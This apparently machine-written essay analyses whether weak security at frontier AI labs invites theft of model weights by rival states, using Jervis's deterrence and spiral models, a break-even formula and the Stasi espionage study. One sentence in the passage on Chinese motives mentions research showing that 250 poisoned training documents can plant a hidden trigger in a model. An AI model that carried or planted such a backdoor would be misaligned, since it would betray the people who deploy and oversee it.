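# Does weak security at AI labs invite theft by rival states? The deterrence-model argument

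## What do the deterrence model and the spiral model claim?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Governments have come to see these models as a source of economic and military strength, so protecting the labs from theft and sabotage has become a matter of international politics as well as office security. Some analysts fear that raising the security of the labs' systems, staff and premises will frighten rival states and intensify an arms race. Others argue that visibly insecure labs make espionage more rewarding and their country look irresolute, so stronger security would deter theft and make the competition more stable.

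Each camp relies on an older account of how conflicts between states begin. The American political scientist Robert Jervis compared the two in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the deterrence model, conflict starts when an aggressor sees concessions or weakness as a sign that it can take more. In the spiral model, conflict starts when each side mistakes the other's defensive measures for hostile ones and responds in kind. The claim that weak lab security invites theft applies the deterrence model.

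### What there is to steal

The most valuable thing a thief could take from a frontier lab is probably the file containing a model's weights. A modern AI model is a neural network, a very long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by, which determine its abilities. A lab starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them over months, on thousands of specialised chips, until the network's outputs are good. A thief who copies the final weights gets the result of this training, and of the years of research behind it, without repeating either. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. The lab keeps its own copy and may not notice the theft.

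A thief cannot learn from the stolen file alone how the lab trained the model, and the copy starts to become outdated as soon as the lab trains a better one. Still, a government that could not have built the model gets to use the result of years of someone else's work by getting the file out. RAND, an American research institute, grades labs on five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to how strong an attacker their protection of the weights can withstand.

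### The deterrence model

The deterrence model describes a conflict between an aggressor and a status quo power, meaning a government content with things as they are. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a set of course notes on Jervis's third chapter, breaks the process into steps. The status quo power makes a concession, mistakenly expecting better behaviour in return. The aggressor believes that its threats extracted the concession, concludes that more threats will extract more, and raises its demands. At some point the status quo power changes course and warns that it will fight over the next demand. Because the status quo power conceded before, the aggressor wrongly doubts the warning and moves too far, which can start a war.

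Under the deterrence model, threats of punishment are safer than concessions, and a government keeps the peace by refusing to yield, especially early on, before it has a record of yielding.

The usual example is the 1930s. At Munich in 1938 Britain and France let Germany take the border regions of Czechoslovakia. Six months later German troops were in Prague, and in September 1939 they invaded Poland despite a British guarantee. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, called the deterrence model the "World War II model" for this reason. He wrote that the appeasers misread Hitler and that Hitler underestimated their determination. Hitler doubted in the summer of 1939 that Britain would fight, and in the spring of 1940 he expected it to make peace.

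Jervis noted that the deterrence model only approximates the 1930s, the case behind it. He thought war would have come even if both sides had seen each other clearly, since each preferred fighting to the concessions that peace required. Had Britain and France understood Hitler, they would have fought earlier and on better terms. The 1930s are therefore good evidence that concessions do not satisfy a determined aggressor, but weaker evidence that firmness would have kept the peace, which is the model's most important claim for anyone who hopes to deter.

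### The spiral model and the security dilemma

In the spiral model, both governments mainly want to be safe. One builds weapons or issues threats to protect itself, and assumes its neighbour knows it means no harm. The neighbour sees only the weapons and arms in reply. Because the first government takes its own harmlessness for granted, it can explain this reply only as malice, and it decides that its first measures were too mild. Two states with minor differences can end up at war this way. The basic mistake, which both sides can make, is to believe that pressure will improve the other's behaviour when it makes it worse. The model therefore implies that conciliation is safer than threats, which is the opposite of what the deterrence model implies.

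The mistake can sound reasonable, as in an argument Jervis cites from Richard Perle, later an assistant secretary of defense under Ronald Reagan. Perle argued that when in doubt about Soviet intentions, the United States should build up its arms. If the Soviets were aggressive, it would need them, and if they were not, it would only have wasted some money. Perle left out the possibility that a Soviet Union with no aggressive plans would be frightened by the build-up and respond to it.

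The spiral model rests on the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasted states with householders, who can bar their windows or move to a safer neighbourhood without alarming anyone but criminals, whereas the means a state uses to protect itself can often also be used to attack others. According to a line from the 1976 book quoted in NonZero Newsletter, states that seek the ability to defend themselves "get too much and too little". They get too much because the same forces would let them attack, and too little because their neighbours arm in response, which cancels the added safety.

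Jervis's example was the naval rivalry before 1914. Britain needed a fleet big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that size also threatened any country with a coast to raid or trade to cut off. When Germany built a large navy, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, complained to King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring anyone nearer to Berlin. He was right, but the British, unlike the Germans, tended to overlook that the Royal Navy could cut Germany off from its colonies and overseas trade in any quarrel.

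This example is no clearer than the one from the 1930s. Ten years later Jervis accepted that prewar judgments of intentions may have been broadly accurate, and he suspected that Germany would have gone to war in July 1914 even if it had known it would face Britain, France and Russia together. Evidence of German ambition does not settle the matter either. Glaser (1992) observed in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* that discrediting the spiral model requires showing that Germany's interest in war did not itself grow out of insecurity.

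The security dilemma is easily confused with the spiral model, but it can operate between governments that understand each other perfectly, since a fleet that could blockade a country endangers it whatever the admirals intend. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare reserve the term "spiral model" for conflicts that misperception feeds, and treat those that come from security competition as tragic spirals. The difference matters in practice because explanation and reassurance can clear up a misunderstanding but do much less about a real danger.

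A state can sometimes become safer without triggering the security dilemma. In the 1978 article, Jervis argued that states that are hard to conquer can be relaxed, because they have time to see what others do before responding. He thought the best arrangement was a mostly passive invulnerability, which protects a state without giving it the means to threaten others. If a state becomes safe by becoming stronger than everyone else, its neighbours have good reason to worry.

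### Two models, one disagreement

People who argue about these models often agree on more than they realise. Jervis thought they disagreed mostly about what a particular adversary wants, and only a little about theory. A hawk and a dove may both accept that concessions embolden an aggressor and that threats alarm a frightened state, but disagree about which kind of state they face. This is hard to find out, and governments have sometimes resorted to asking the adversary directly, as the United States did with Stalin after the Second World War.

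The course of events alone does not show which model applies. Rising tension may come from a spiral, or it may be an existing conflict coming into the open. Relations between the United States and Japan worsened through the 1930s until the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Jervis did not call this a case for the spiral model, because Japan would rather risk defeat than give up its dominance of China, and the United States would rather fight than accept that dominance.

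He thought that states overestimate the hostility of others more often than they underestimate it, partly because threats are dramatic and cooperative acts pass almost unnoticed. This tendency is a reason for caution before applying the deterrence model, though it doesn't settle any particular case. He advised looking for policies that would not fail disastrously if the government had misjudged its adversary, which means combining firmness with reassurance. He admitted that neither politicians nor scholars had worked out how to do this.

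### What the deterrence model takes for granted

The name "deterrence model" causes confusion, and Glaser tried to clear it up. Deterrence theory in general is the study of how one state dissuades another from acting, and a person can accept it while holding no particular view of what the adversary is like. Whoever uses the deterrence model has taken a position on five further matters:

1. The adversary is highly expansionist. Glaser's word is "greedy", for a state that wants to expand for reasons other than its own security. A security-seeking state wants what others have only in so far as this makes it safer.
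2. The two states have few interests in common, so there is little for conciliation to build on. In the spiral model their differences are bridgeable.
3. The adversary understands that the defender is satisfied with the status quo. An adversary who knows this will not mistake a precaution for a preparation to attack, and that is why the model treats firmness as nearly free of risk.
4. The adversary reads concessions as weakness, and so comes to underrate the defender's resolve.
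5. Credibility is tightly connected across issues. A retreat over one matter lowers what the adversary expects of the defender over all the others. Spiral theorists see little connection, and so see little danger to a state's wider reputation in giving way on a single point.

Without the third assumption, a firm policy might provoke the adversary it was meant to restrain. The fourth and fifth are needed to explain why a small concession would matter beyond what it gives up. Jervis himself had doubts about the fifth. In the 1988 article he remarked on how little either superpower had suffered in the Cold War from retreats it had expected to be damaging.

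Glaser objected that the two models leave out some kinds of adversary, most importantly a state that is both greedy and insecure. Such a state will exploit weakness but also feel threatened by strength, so neither model's advice is safe to follow with it. His article treats greed and insecurity as separate traits that vary by degree, which makes his vocabulary more useful than dividing states into aggressors and peaceful ones.

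### Capability, resolve, denial and punishment

In *Deterrence and Perception*, an article from the early 1980s, Jervis says that one side deters another by convincing it that the expected value of an action is smaller than the expected punishment, which depends on how bad the penalty would be and how likely it is. Suppose a government values some gain at 10 and fears a penalty of 50. If it thinks the chance of the penalty is one in ten, the expected punishment is 5 and it goes ahead. If it thinks the chance is three in ten, the expected punishment is 15 and it holds back. These are the target's own estimates, so even a strong and fully determined defender fails to deter if the target believes otherwise.

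The size of the penalty depends largely on a state's capability, and its likelihood depends heavily on resolve, the state's willingness to bear costs to defend an interest. A state can be capable and still seem to lack the resolve to use its full strength. According to Jervis, Japan's leaders in 1941 knew that attacking Pearl Harbor would mean war with the United States. Many nevertheless expected a limited war followed by a settlement, because they thought Washington had too little at stake to make an all-out effort. Observers can count ships, but they have to infer resolve from conduct, and Jervis acknowledged that scholars knew remarkably little about how such inferences work. He could not say whether a reputation for weakness attaches to a leader, a regime or a whole country, or how quickly it fades.

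Glenn Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) gave the field its standard distinction between deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial. Punishment discourages an attack by threatening to penalize the attacker afterwards, while denial discourages it by making it unlikely to succeed or too difficult to mount. An economic sanction against a country that steals software is an attempt at punishment, and a well-guarded server is an attempt at denial. A threat of punishment deters only to the extent that the target believes somebody will carry it out, but denial can work even if the target expects no retaliation.

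### From wars to stolen files

Jervis wrote about states, and his examples are crises, naval races and invasions, so applying his model to the theft of a company's files needs defending. In *Deterrence Theory Revisited* (1979), he warned that it is unclear where deterrence theory stops applying.

One difficulty in applying the deterrence model to AI labs is identifying the concession. At Munich, the British government chose to give way, and Hitler could see that it had. A company that is careless with its passwords has not conceded anything to a rival state, and its government may not know about the carelessness. The model applies only if the rival treats the company's poor security as evidence about the government's resolve. The rival might do so, particularly if the government had the power to order better security and never used it, but it might equally attribute the poor security to commercial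 hurry.

Theft also lacks the open demands and warnings that lead from one step of the deterrence model to the next. A spy service does not announce what it wants, and the victim may draw no line for it to cross. The nearest equivalent to the war at the end of the model would be retaliation far harsher than the thief expected after getting away with earlier thefts.

Some features of model weights suit the deterrence model. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, one condition that makes concessions dangerous is that the thing conceded strengthens the taker, so that its aims grow along with its means. A capable AI model fits this condition because its new owner can use it for research, including research into the next model. The security dilemma may also be milder here than it was for the Royal Navy. Guarding a file seems less threatening to rivals than building a battleship, although a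 rival may worry about what the lab is doing in secret.

A state's motives are harder to infer from theft than from invasion, because a greedy state and a frightened one would both have reason to copy a powerful model within reach. If rival states steal from poorly defended labs only because it is easy, better security should reduce theft through ordinary denial, by making it harder. Jervis's deterrence model is needed for the further claim that a rival will also infer from an unguarded lab that the country behind it will not defend its interests elsewhere.

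## Why might a poorly secured AI lab invite theft?

People who warn that weak security at AI labs invites theft make one or both of two arguments. The opportunity argument is that weak security makes something valuable easy to steal. The signal argument is that a rival concludes from weak security that the country will not defend what it values, and later attempts bolder acts. The two arguments need different premises, and most of the published case for hardening the labs uses only the opportunity argument.

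### The opportunity strand

The argument from opportunity goes like this:

1. A frontier lab holds something that would be worth a great deal to a rival state, such as a model's weights or the methods behind its training.
2. The lab's defences are weak enough to give the rival's spies a good chance of getting it at low cost.
3. The rival expects little punishment if the victim discovers the theft.
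4. A state steals when it expects the gain to exceed the cost, including any punishment.
5. Therefore the rival will try to steal from the lab.

None of these premises depends on why the rival wants the model, so the argument applies to both greedy and security-seeking states. The conclusion that stronger security would reduce theft overall also assumes that the rival has no other way to get the same capability that is nearly as easy. Otherwise, its spies may turn to a supplier or a less careful lab.

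Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made an early version of the case in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected American labs to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work, within a few years, and he regarded it as the most powerful weapon ever developed. He worried about the weights of an AGI model, but thought the labs' algorithmic secrets, the technical discoveries that make better models possible, needed protection sooner. He argued that China would gain little from the weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's model at the time, but could use the discoveries in later models. He estimated that stealing them would be worth at least as much to China as a tenfold increase in computing power. By comparison, he thought American export controls on chips had raised Chinese labs' computing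 costs perhaps threefold.

He thought the secrets would cost very little to steal compared with their value. Thousands of people had access to the most important ones, and a Chinese lab could offer any of them $100 million to change employers. He estimated that the secrets were worth hundreds of billions of dollars to China, so such an offer would cost at most a tenth of one per cent of their value.

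*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion column published in The Cipher Brief in the first half of 2025, takes up the same strand of the argument and claims that China had both the motive and the means to steal American models. The columnist was most worried about models that labs test and use internally before release. China had a motive, the columnist argued, because the United States led by only an estimated seven to ten months and because a thief could get around the chip controls through distillation, which means training smaller, cheaper models on the stolen model's outputs. The columnist cited recent break-ins at Microsoft, the State Department and American telephone companies as evidence that Chinese hackers also had the means.

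In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold also argued that weak security creates an opportunity for theft. He complained that labs under "active siege" by foreign spies still operated like ordinary technology companies. He cited a finding by the firm Gladstone AI that attacks costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a data centre, though this is the price of sabotage, and theft may cost more.

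Arnold had little faith in punishment, calling prosecutions "fundamentally reactive" because they catch spies who have already got in. For the riskiest models he wanted government-audited data centres, vetted staff and a classification system that would make the models state secrets. In *25 Years After 9/11*, his written testimony to Congress in July 2026, the security analyst Seth Jones gave reasons why a thief might expect to go unpunished. Operations below the level of open war are cheap and often deniable, and a state can conduct some of them, including hacking, from its own territory. The victim may avoid naming the culprit because it fears escalation or wants to protect its intelligence sources.

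Past thefts offer further support for this argument. In *America's Endangered AI*, a *Foreign Affairs* article, Heiding and Inglis (2026) cited a catalogue of more than 300 severe cases of Chinese cyber-espionage and intellectual property theft between 1995 and 2024, compiled by researchers at Harvard and Berkeley. Heiding and Inglis wrote that the United States had failed to secure its assets in every case. But any list of successful thefts will show that the victims' security failed. To learn whether better security discourages thieves, one would also need to count failed attempts and the targets that spies left alone.

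In Aschenbrenner's account, the value of the prize determines how hard a rival tries to steal it, and the quality of the defences determines whether the rival succeeds. This is a further difficulty for the idea that weak security invites theft. He thought China had not yet grasped the importance of AGI, and that once it did, it would spend billions of dollars and employ thousands of people to get into American labs. He also cited a security expert's estimate that, even after a crash programme by the companies, China could probably steal the weights if it made this its top priority. Getting the probability down to single digits would more or less take a government project. If the prize is that valuable, better security may defeat many attempts without discouraging the rival from making them.

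His main historical example has the same limitation. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi, after repeated appeals from his colleague Leo Szilard, held back measurements suggesting that graphite would work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German physicists, misled by a faulty measurement of their own, chose heavy water instead, and Aschenbrenner believes this choice doomed their bomb project. In his account, secrecy worked by keeping the Germans ignorant, not by persuading them to give up.

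### The signal strand

The argument from signals needs a rival that interprets what it sees:

1. The rival's leaders learn that the lab is poorly protected.
2. They believe that the lab's government knows this and could correct it.
3. They conclude that the government lacks resolve, and do not put the weakness down to ignorance, slow administration or reluctance to interfere with private companies.
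4. They expect the government to show the same lack of resolve over its other interests.
5. They are greedy in Glaser's sense, so they want to exploit the opening.
6. Therefore they will attempt bolder acts later, against the labs or elsewhere.

Heiding and Inglis came closest to this argument. They wrote that America's "limited response and failed cyber deterrence have encouraged further aggression". They wanted Washington to declare large-scale theft of AI technology a strategic attack and respond with sanctions, tighter export controls, prosecutions and, if necessary, cyber operations against the attacker's infrastructure. They also called for binding minimum security controls at frontier labs, so their case uses both strands. In their account, however, rivals are encouraged by Washington's weak response to earlier thefts rather than by weak security at the labs, so a government could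 secure every lab without changing that impression of weakness.

It is also unclear how much a rival learns from a weak response. A spy service that has got away with ten thefts has good reason to expect to get away with an eleventh, but the opportunity strand already includes this lesson about the penalty for theft. The aggressor Jervis describes also concludes that a country which tolerates theft will give way on other issues, such as a disputed island. Heiding and Inglis gave no example of a rival that reasoned this way.

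Similar ideas came up on 21 July 2026, when the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on threats to the United States 25 years after the September 11 attacks. In his opening statement, the chairman, Rick Crawford, said that China and Russia "exploit domestic security gaps" (House Intelligence Committee, *Chairman Crawford, Rep. Stefanik Open Full Committee Hearing*, 2026). Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, told members that China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian spy agency, would now be looking at frontier model companies. He wanted the government to rethink counterintelligence because it no longer holds all the important secrets itself, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI, also said that spies had a wider range of targets,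 especially among private companies. Both men's reported remarks about spying concern the opportunity to steal. Buchanan also criticised the Trump administration for easing restrictions on chip exports to China, and called for stricter enforcement to stop China catching up.

H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, supplied one premise of the signal strand when he described an "axis of hostile aggressor states" centred on China and Russia (IANS, *US warned China, AI reshape post-9/11 threat*, 2026). Jervis's model requires this kind of adversary. McMaster also called the United States "extraordinarily negligent" about China (IANS, *US extraordinarily negligent on China*, 2026), but he was complaining that Washington had focused on terrorism after 2001 and let its counterintelligence fall behind. Nothing in his reported remarks suggests that Beijing took this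 inattention for a lack of resolve, so his case about theft also rests on opportunity. He separately told Congress that a physical military response to cyber adversaries should be on the table (Threat Beat, *Physical military response should be on table to battle cyber adversaries*). That proposal concerns resolve, but it was about hostile hacking in general.

Two other witnesses in 2026 spoke of boldness or resolve without making the signal argument. Yusuf Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, told a House committee in April that Chinese companies steal because they lack the capital, talent and chips to compete directly. He called them "emboldened", but attributed this to a Communist Party desperate to overtake the United States, and he asked Congress to let the Pentagon set minimum security standards for labs. David Feith, in *A New Counterintelligence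 Map for the AI Age*, testified to the House Intelligence Committee after the July hearing. He complained that, despite many warnings about China, Washington had never mobilised as it did after Sputnik. A rival might well draw conclusions about American resolve from that record, but Feith was more concerned with whether the country would secure its weak points before Beijing exploited them. He asked for "consequences for state-backed circumvention" only in connection with distillation.

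Several supporters of hardening also explain the weak security in ways that make it poor evidence of a lack of resolve. Aschenbrenner blamed competition between the labs, because a lab that accepts a 10 per cent slowdown to improve security may lose to its competitors, even though the country would be better off if every lab accepted it. He also wrote that the national security adviser would have a breakdown if he understood how bad security was, which implies that the adviser did not. The columnist in The Cipher Brief feared that Chinese hackers might come to know more about unreleased models than American security officials did. A rival that accepted these explanations would conclude that the companies were in a hurry and the government was badly informed.

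Arnold's explanation fits the signal strand better, although he did not use it that way. He blamed the light-touch approach that the White House adopted in its 2025 AI Action Plan. Because that policy was published, a rival could reasonably treat it as a deliberate choice, which would reveal more about the government than an oversight would.

### How the strands come apart

Suppose a lab has weak security, but its government punishes every theft it discovers. Spies can get in easily, but they have no reason to doubt the government's resolve. Now suppose a lab has excellent security in a country that has ignored many thefts from other industries. Few spies will get in, but a rival may still expect the country to back down elsewhere. Tighter security might even confirm that expectation, since a government may strengthen its defenses because it is unwilling to retaliate.

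The strands also differ over secrecy and timing. If a lab improves its defences in secret, theft becomes harder at once, but its government's reputation doesn't improve until spies encounter the new defences. A reputation for weakness may also last after the weakness is fixed.

Some evidence could distinguish the opportunity strand of the argument from the signal strand. If opportunity drives theft, spies should concentrate on valuable targets that are easy to enter, and give up on a target once it becomes hard to enter. If signals matter too, a rival that has robbed the labs without consequence should then act more boldly where lab security is irrelevant, for example in a territorial dispute. Repeated theft from the same labs would fit both strands, so it cannot confirm the signal strand.

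### Is this really Jervis's argument?

Aschenbrenner, Arnold, Heiding and Inglis, Feith and the Cipher Brief columnist do not cite Jervis, and press reports of the July hearing record no mention of him by Cilluffo, McMaster or Buchanan. The "deterrence model" label is therefore an analyst's reconstruction of their case. It fits the argument that weak security sends a signal to rivals, but the argument that weak security gives them an opportunity requires only deterrence by denial.

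Heiding and Inglis wrote about deterrence, but they meant threats of punishment in general, which Glaser distinguished from the deterrence model. The distinction matters because a reader who thinks China is mainly afraid of falling behind has good reason to doubt the signal strand but could still accept nearly everything Aschenbrenner and Arnold wrote about locks.

### What hardening is supposed to achieve

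Both strands support hardening the labs, and from them come two claims about its results.

The more modest claim is that hardening reduces theft. Counting break-ins at the labs is not enough to test this, because if a rival switches from stealing weights to distillation, or from a well-guarded lab to its suppliers, the labs will be safer but the rival will still acquire much the same capability. Thefts could also fall because the rival fails more often, and only a fall in attempts would show that hardening deters.

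The more ambitious claim is that better security at AI labs would make competition between states more stable. For Aschenbrenner, this depends on the size of the American lead. A lead of a year or two would leave time to make AI safe, while a lead of a month or two would mean a breakneck race in which both sides neglected precautions. Feith warned that espionage can end such a lead, recalling that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only until Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project. On the view that security signals a country's resolve, competition also becomes more stable because rivals challenge a country less often when they respect its resolve. But better security could prevent theft without making competition more stable, since a rival that can no longer steal from the labs, or see what they are building, may become more afraid of them.

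## How do stronger defences change a state's decision to steal?

The opportunity argument assumes that a state steals when it expects to gain more than it loses. We can write this assumption as a formula to work out how much a lab's defences must improve before the state gives up, which depends mostly on how much the state wants the model.

Let p be the chance that an operation succeeds, V the value of the haul to the thief's government, and C the cost of the operation. Let q be the chance that the victim identifies the thief, and S the penalty that follows if it does. An attempt brings in pV on average, costs C whether or not it works, and carries an expected penalty of qS. The state should steal if

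pV − C − qS > 0

Moving C and qS to the other side and dividing by V gives the break-even chance of success, p*:

p* = (C + qS) / V

A state tries to steal only when it rates its chance of success, p, above p*. Hardening provides deterrence by denial, lowering p because more attempts fail and raising C because spies need better tools and more time. Punishment works through q and S. These are all the state's own estimates, and its spies may know little about a lab's defences.

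### A worked example

In an invented example, a rival values a lab's latest model at $1,000 million, and breaking in would cost $20 million. The rival sees a one in ten chance that the victim will identify it and impose a penalty worth $300 million, so the expected penalty, qS, is $30 million. The break-even chance of success is therefore (20 + 30) / 1,000, or 5 per cent. If the lab hardens its systems and the cost of breaking in rises to $200 million, the break-even chance becomes (200 + 30) / 1,000, or 23 per cent. Operations with a chance of success between 5 and 23 per cent would then no longer look worthwhile to the rival.

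If the rival values the same model at 100,000, which is $100 billion, the break-even chance falls back to 0.23 per cent.

| Illustrative case ($ million) | V | C | qS | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak defences, modest haul | 1,000 | 20 | 30 | 5% |
| Strong defences, modest haul | 1,000 | 200 | 30 | 23% |
| Weak defences, very valuable haul | 100,000 | 20 | 30 | 0.05% |
| Strong defences, very valuable haul | 100,000 | 200 | 30 | 0.23% |

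When the haul is very valuable, the cost of the operation hardly matters. Hardening adds 180 to that cost, while each percentage point the lab takes off p, the chance of success, lowers the rival's expected gain by 1,000. Defences that make theft more expensive can therefore deter a thief with modest aims, but against a rival that badly wants the model, they have to make the theft fail.

Penalties have the same problem. A rival with a one in five chance of stealing the $100 billion model expects to gain $20 billion, so the expected penalty has to exceed $19.8 billion to deter it. If the rival thinks the victim will identify it half the time, the penalty must be nearly $40 billion. It would take historical evidence to show whether governments have ever deterred theft with penalties of any size.

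Aschenbrenner's figures imply a still lower p*. The $100 million bribe he imagined would break even at a 0.1 per cent chance of success or less, if the thief expects no penalty. He also wrote in *Situational Awareness* that a rival which understood the stakes would "pay any cost" to get into the labs. Taken literally, that makes V unlimited and p* zero.

The formula also implies that a signal of weak resolve has little effect on the decision to steal. Suppose a rival concludes from a lab's weak security that the government lacks resolve, and stops expecting any penalty. p* then falls from 5 per cent to 2 per cent in the first row of the table, and from 0.23 per cent to 0.20 per cent in the last. If weak security does harm by making a country look irresolute, most of that harm must occur in other disputes, where the penalty is a larger part of the rival's calculation.

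### Trying again

A spy service that fails can try again. If each attempt independently has a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is about 33 per cent (1 − 0.98^20). To keep that chance below 10 per cent, the lab has to reduce each attempt's chance of success to about half a per cent.

Whether the service persists also depends on V, the value of the haul. With the modest haul and weak defences, a 2 per cent chance of success is worth $20 million and an attempt costs $50 million, including the expected penalty, so the service would not start. With the $100 billion haul and strong defences, the same chance is worth $2 billion and an attempt costs $230 million. The service should then keep trying until it succeeds, which on average takes fifty attempts and costs under 12 per cent of the haul's value.

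Independence is a strong assumption, and it could fail in either direction. If "2 per cent" means a one in fifty chance that the lab has an unnoticed hole which any attempt would find, twenty attempts do no better than one. But attackers may learn from each failure, which would make later attempts more likely to succeed. Andrew Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, raised this worry in testimony to a congressional commission, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026). He argued that layering many imperfect barriers breaks down as a defence against an AI system that keeps probing and learns where the holes are. AI also makes each attempt cheaper, which lowers p*. Lohn called the overall boost to China's hacking "more hypothetical than realized" at that point.

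### How much is a stolen model worth?

Training costs give a starting point for V. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, the RAND researcher cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. For a newer model, *Protecting Our Edge*, testimony from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites reports that GPT-5 cost more than $2 billion to develop. It also says development costs have tended to grow by a factor of 2.4 each year. If V grew at that rate while C and qS stayed constant, a break-even chance of 5 per cent would fall to about 2 per cent after one year and below 1 per cent after two. A lab would have to keep improving its security just to deter theft as well as before.

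For a government that could train the same model itself, V is roughly the cost of training plus the value of the time saved. V can be much higher for a government that lacks the chips. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, reported that export controls had left China with a large and growing deficit in computing power. It listed industrial espionage among the ways around the controls, along with distillation and several ways to get chips, including smuggling.

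In *Artificial Intelligence*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, RAND's president Matheny (2023) said he was deeply worried about AI that helps create cyber weapons and bioweapons for which no reliable defence exists. He thought such models would most likely be stolen from the United States or built with American technology, including chips. If controls cut off the chips, theft is more attractive than the other remaining routes.

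Chip controls also reduce V in one respect, because a thief needs chips to run a stolen model. A small team of hackers might need few chips, while a government that wanted to use the model across its economy would need many. The controls therefore probably raise the demand for theft most where the thief wants a model for narrow uses, such as hacking.

Lohn thought China's interest in American models had been limited until recently. He said American companies were racing to build the most capable system, while Chinese companies aimed for wide adoption with free models good enough for most uses. Beijing blocked American AI services in China. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had told the Senate that China had bought none of the advanced chips that Washington had recently agreed to sell. Chinese officials also had reason to distrust a foreign model, since researchers had shown that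 250 documents slipped into the training data are enough to plant a hidden trigger, and a government that expects sabotage in a stolen model will value it less.

But Lohn also saw the motive growing. The leading models had started to provide a tactical advantage, particularly in hacking. China could not test Anthropic's Mythos, a model known for finding software flaws, so it would have to steal the model to learn what it could do. The labs also held lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws, which a spy service could use without running a model. V may well have risen faster than training costs suggest.

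### What the Stasi got for its money

The best measurements of the returns to state theft of technology come from East Germany. The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, kept a database of the scientific and technical information that its informants in the West delivered, and the database survived the regime's collapse by luck. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) used it to test whether the spying helped East German industry catch up.

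In their 2017 draft, Glitz and Meyersson use a database of 189,725 items that 2,968 informants supplied to the Stasi. They assigned the items to 16 industrial sectors using keywords added by Stasi evaluators. Computing and electronics received by far the most. For each sector they also estimated total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They then tested whether a large inflow of stolen information over three years, relative to the sector's output, preceded a narrowing of the productivity gap with West Germany over the next three. Their preferred estimate controlled for patenting, the initial size of the gap, lasting differences between sectors, and differences between years.

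In the draft, an inflow one standard deviation larger narrowed the gap by 6.9 percentage points. That estimate could be misleading if the Stasi had sent its spies to industries that were about to catch up anyway. The economists therefore repeated it in two ways, first using only the inflow they could predict from informants already in place in 1970, then using the departures of productive informants, many of whom had probably retired or lost their jobs. Both estimates were larger than the original, though the differences were not statistically significant. The economists also found almost no effect on the gap between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, where Stasi reports should have made no difference.

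According to the published paper, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War without the spying. The draft's figures imply a fall of only about 6 per cent, so the size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Even the larger figure is modest, given that West German industry was nearly three times as productive by then.

The spying was still worth far more than its budget. In the late 1980s, the Stasi's foreign intelligence arm had an annual operating budget of about 17.5 million East German marks plus 13.5 million Deutsche Marks. A former head of its science section put the yearly benefits at more than 1.5 billion East German marks, and the draft's estimate was about 7.3 billion Deutsche Marks in 1988. The economists advise caution with these figures, and an operating budget may leave out much of the real cost. But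 if we count the two currencies at par and use the lower estimate, the benefits were about fifty times the budget. West German counter-intelligence would have had to cut the benefits by roughly 98 per cent before they no longer covered the spending.

Most of that haul was close to useless. The Stasi marked 2.8 per cent of the items it graded for quality as "very valuable", and these accounted for most of the measured gain. A lab that knows which few of its secrets matter could protect those heavily and accept some leakage elsewhere.

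Spying also brought the largest gains in sectors where East Germany was already close to the West, presumably because its engineers could use the information. The Soviet Union often found that stolen technology led to dead ends, according to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth?* (2017). Lohn put Chinese AI models about half a year behind the American leaders, so Chinese developers resemble the strong East German sectors more than the weak ones, which is a reason to expect a high V.

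East German sectors that received more stolen information later filed fewer patents, which suggests that theft replaced some of the country's own research. "It's not a strategy to become a world leader," Meyersson said in remarks reposted by OODA Loop. If the same holds for AI, a rival that cannot steal may put more effort into its own research, which would erode some of the defender's gain. In the draft's simulation, extra patenting would have made up for roughly a quarter of the productivity that East Germany would have lost without espionage.

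The East German case is also relevant to chip controls. The draft describes the spying as largely a response to Western trade embargoes, and the yearly inflow rose from 1979 to a peak of 15,658 items in 1988, as the embargoes tightened. This supports the idea that export controls increase demand for stolen technology. However, the gains from spying were no larger in sectors where East Germany imported much less than West Germany did, so the embargo seems to have led the country to steal more without making each theft more useful.

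It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI. *The benefits of industrial espionage*, BSE Focus' summary of the research, lists the economists' reservations: East Germany had a planned economy, faced an unusually broad embargo and used spying methods that have since changed. They thought the findings might still apply to countries with strong central governments, such as China and Russia. Another difference is that the Stasi mostly took documents and samples that engineers had to understand, whereas model weights work as soon as somebody loads them onto the right chips.

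### Displacement

In the formula so far, the only alternative to theft is doing nothing, but a spy service usually has other options. When one target becomes harder to steal from, the service may move to another target or method, a shift security researchers call displacement. A state therefore steals from a lab only if the theft is worth more than the state's next best option.

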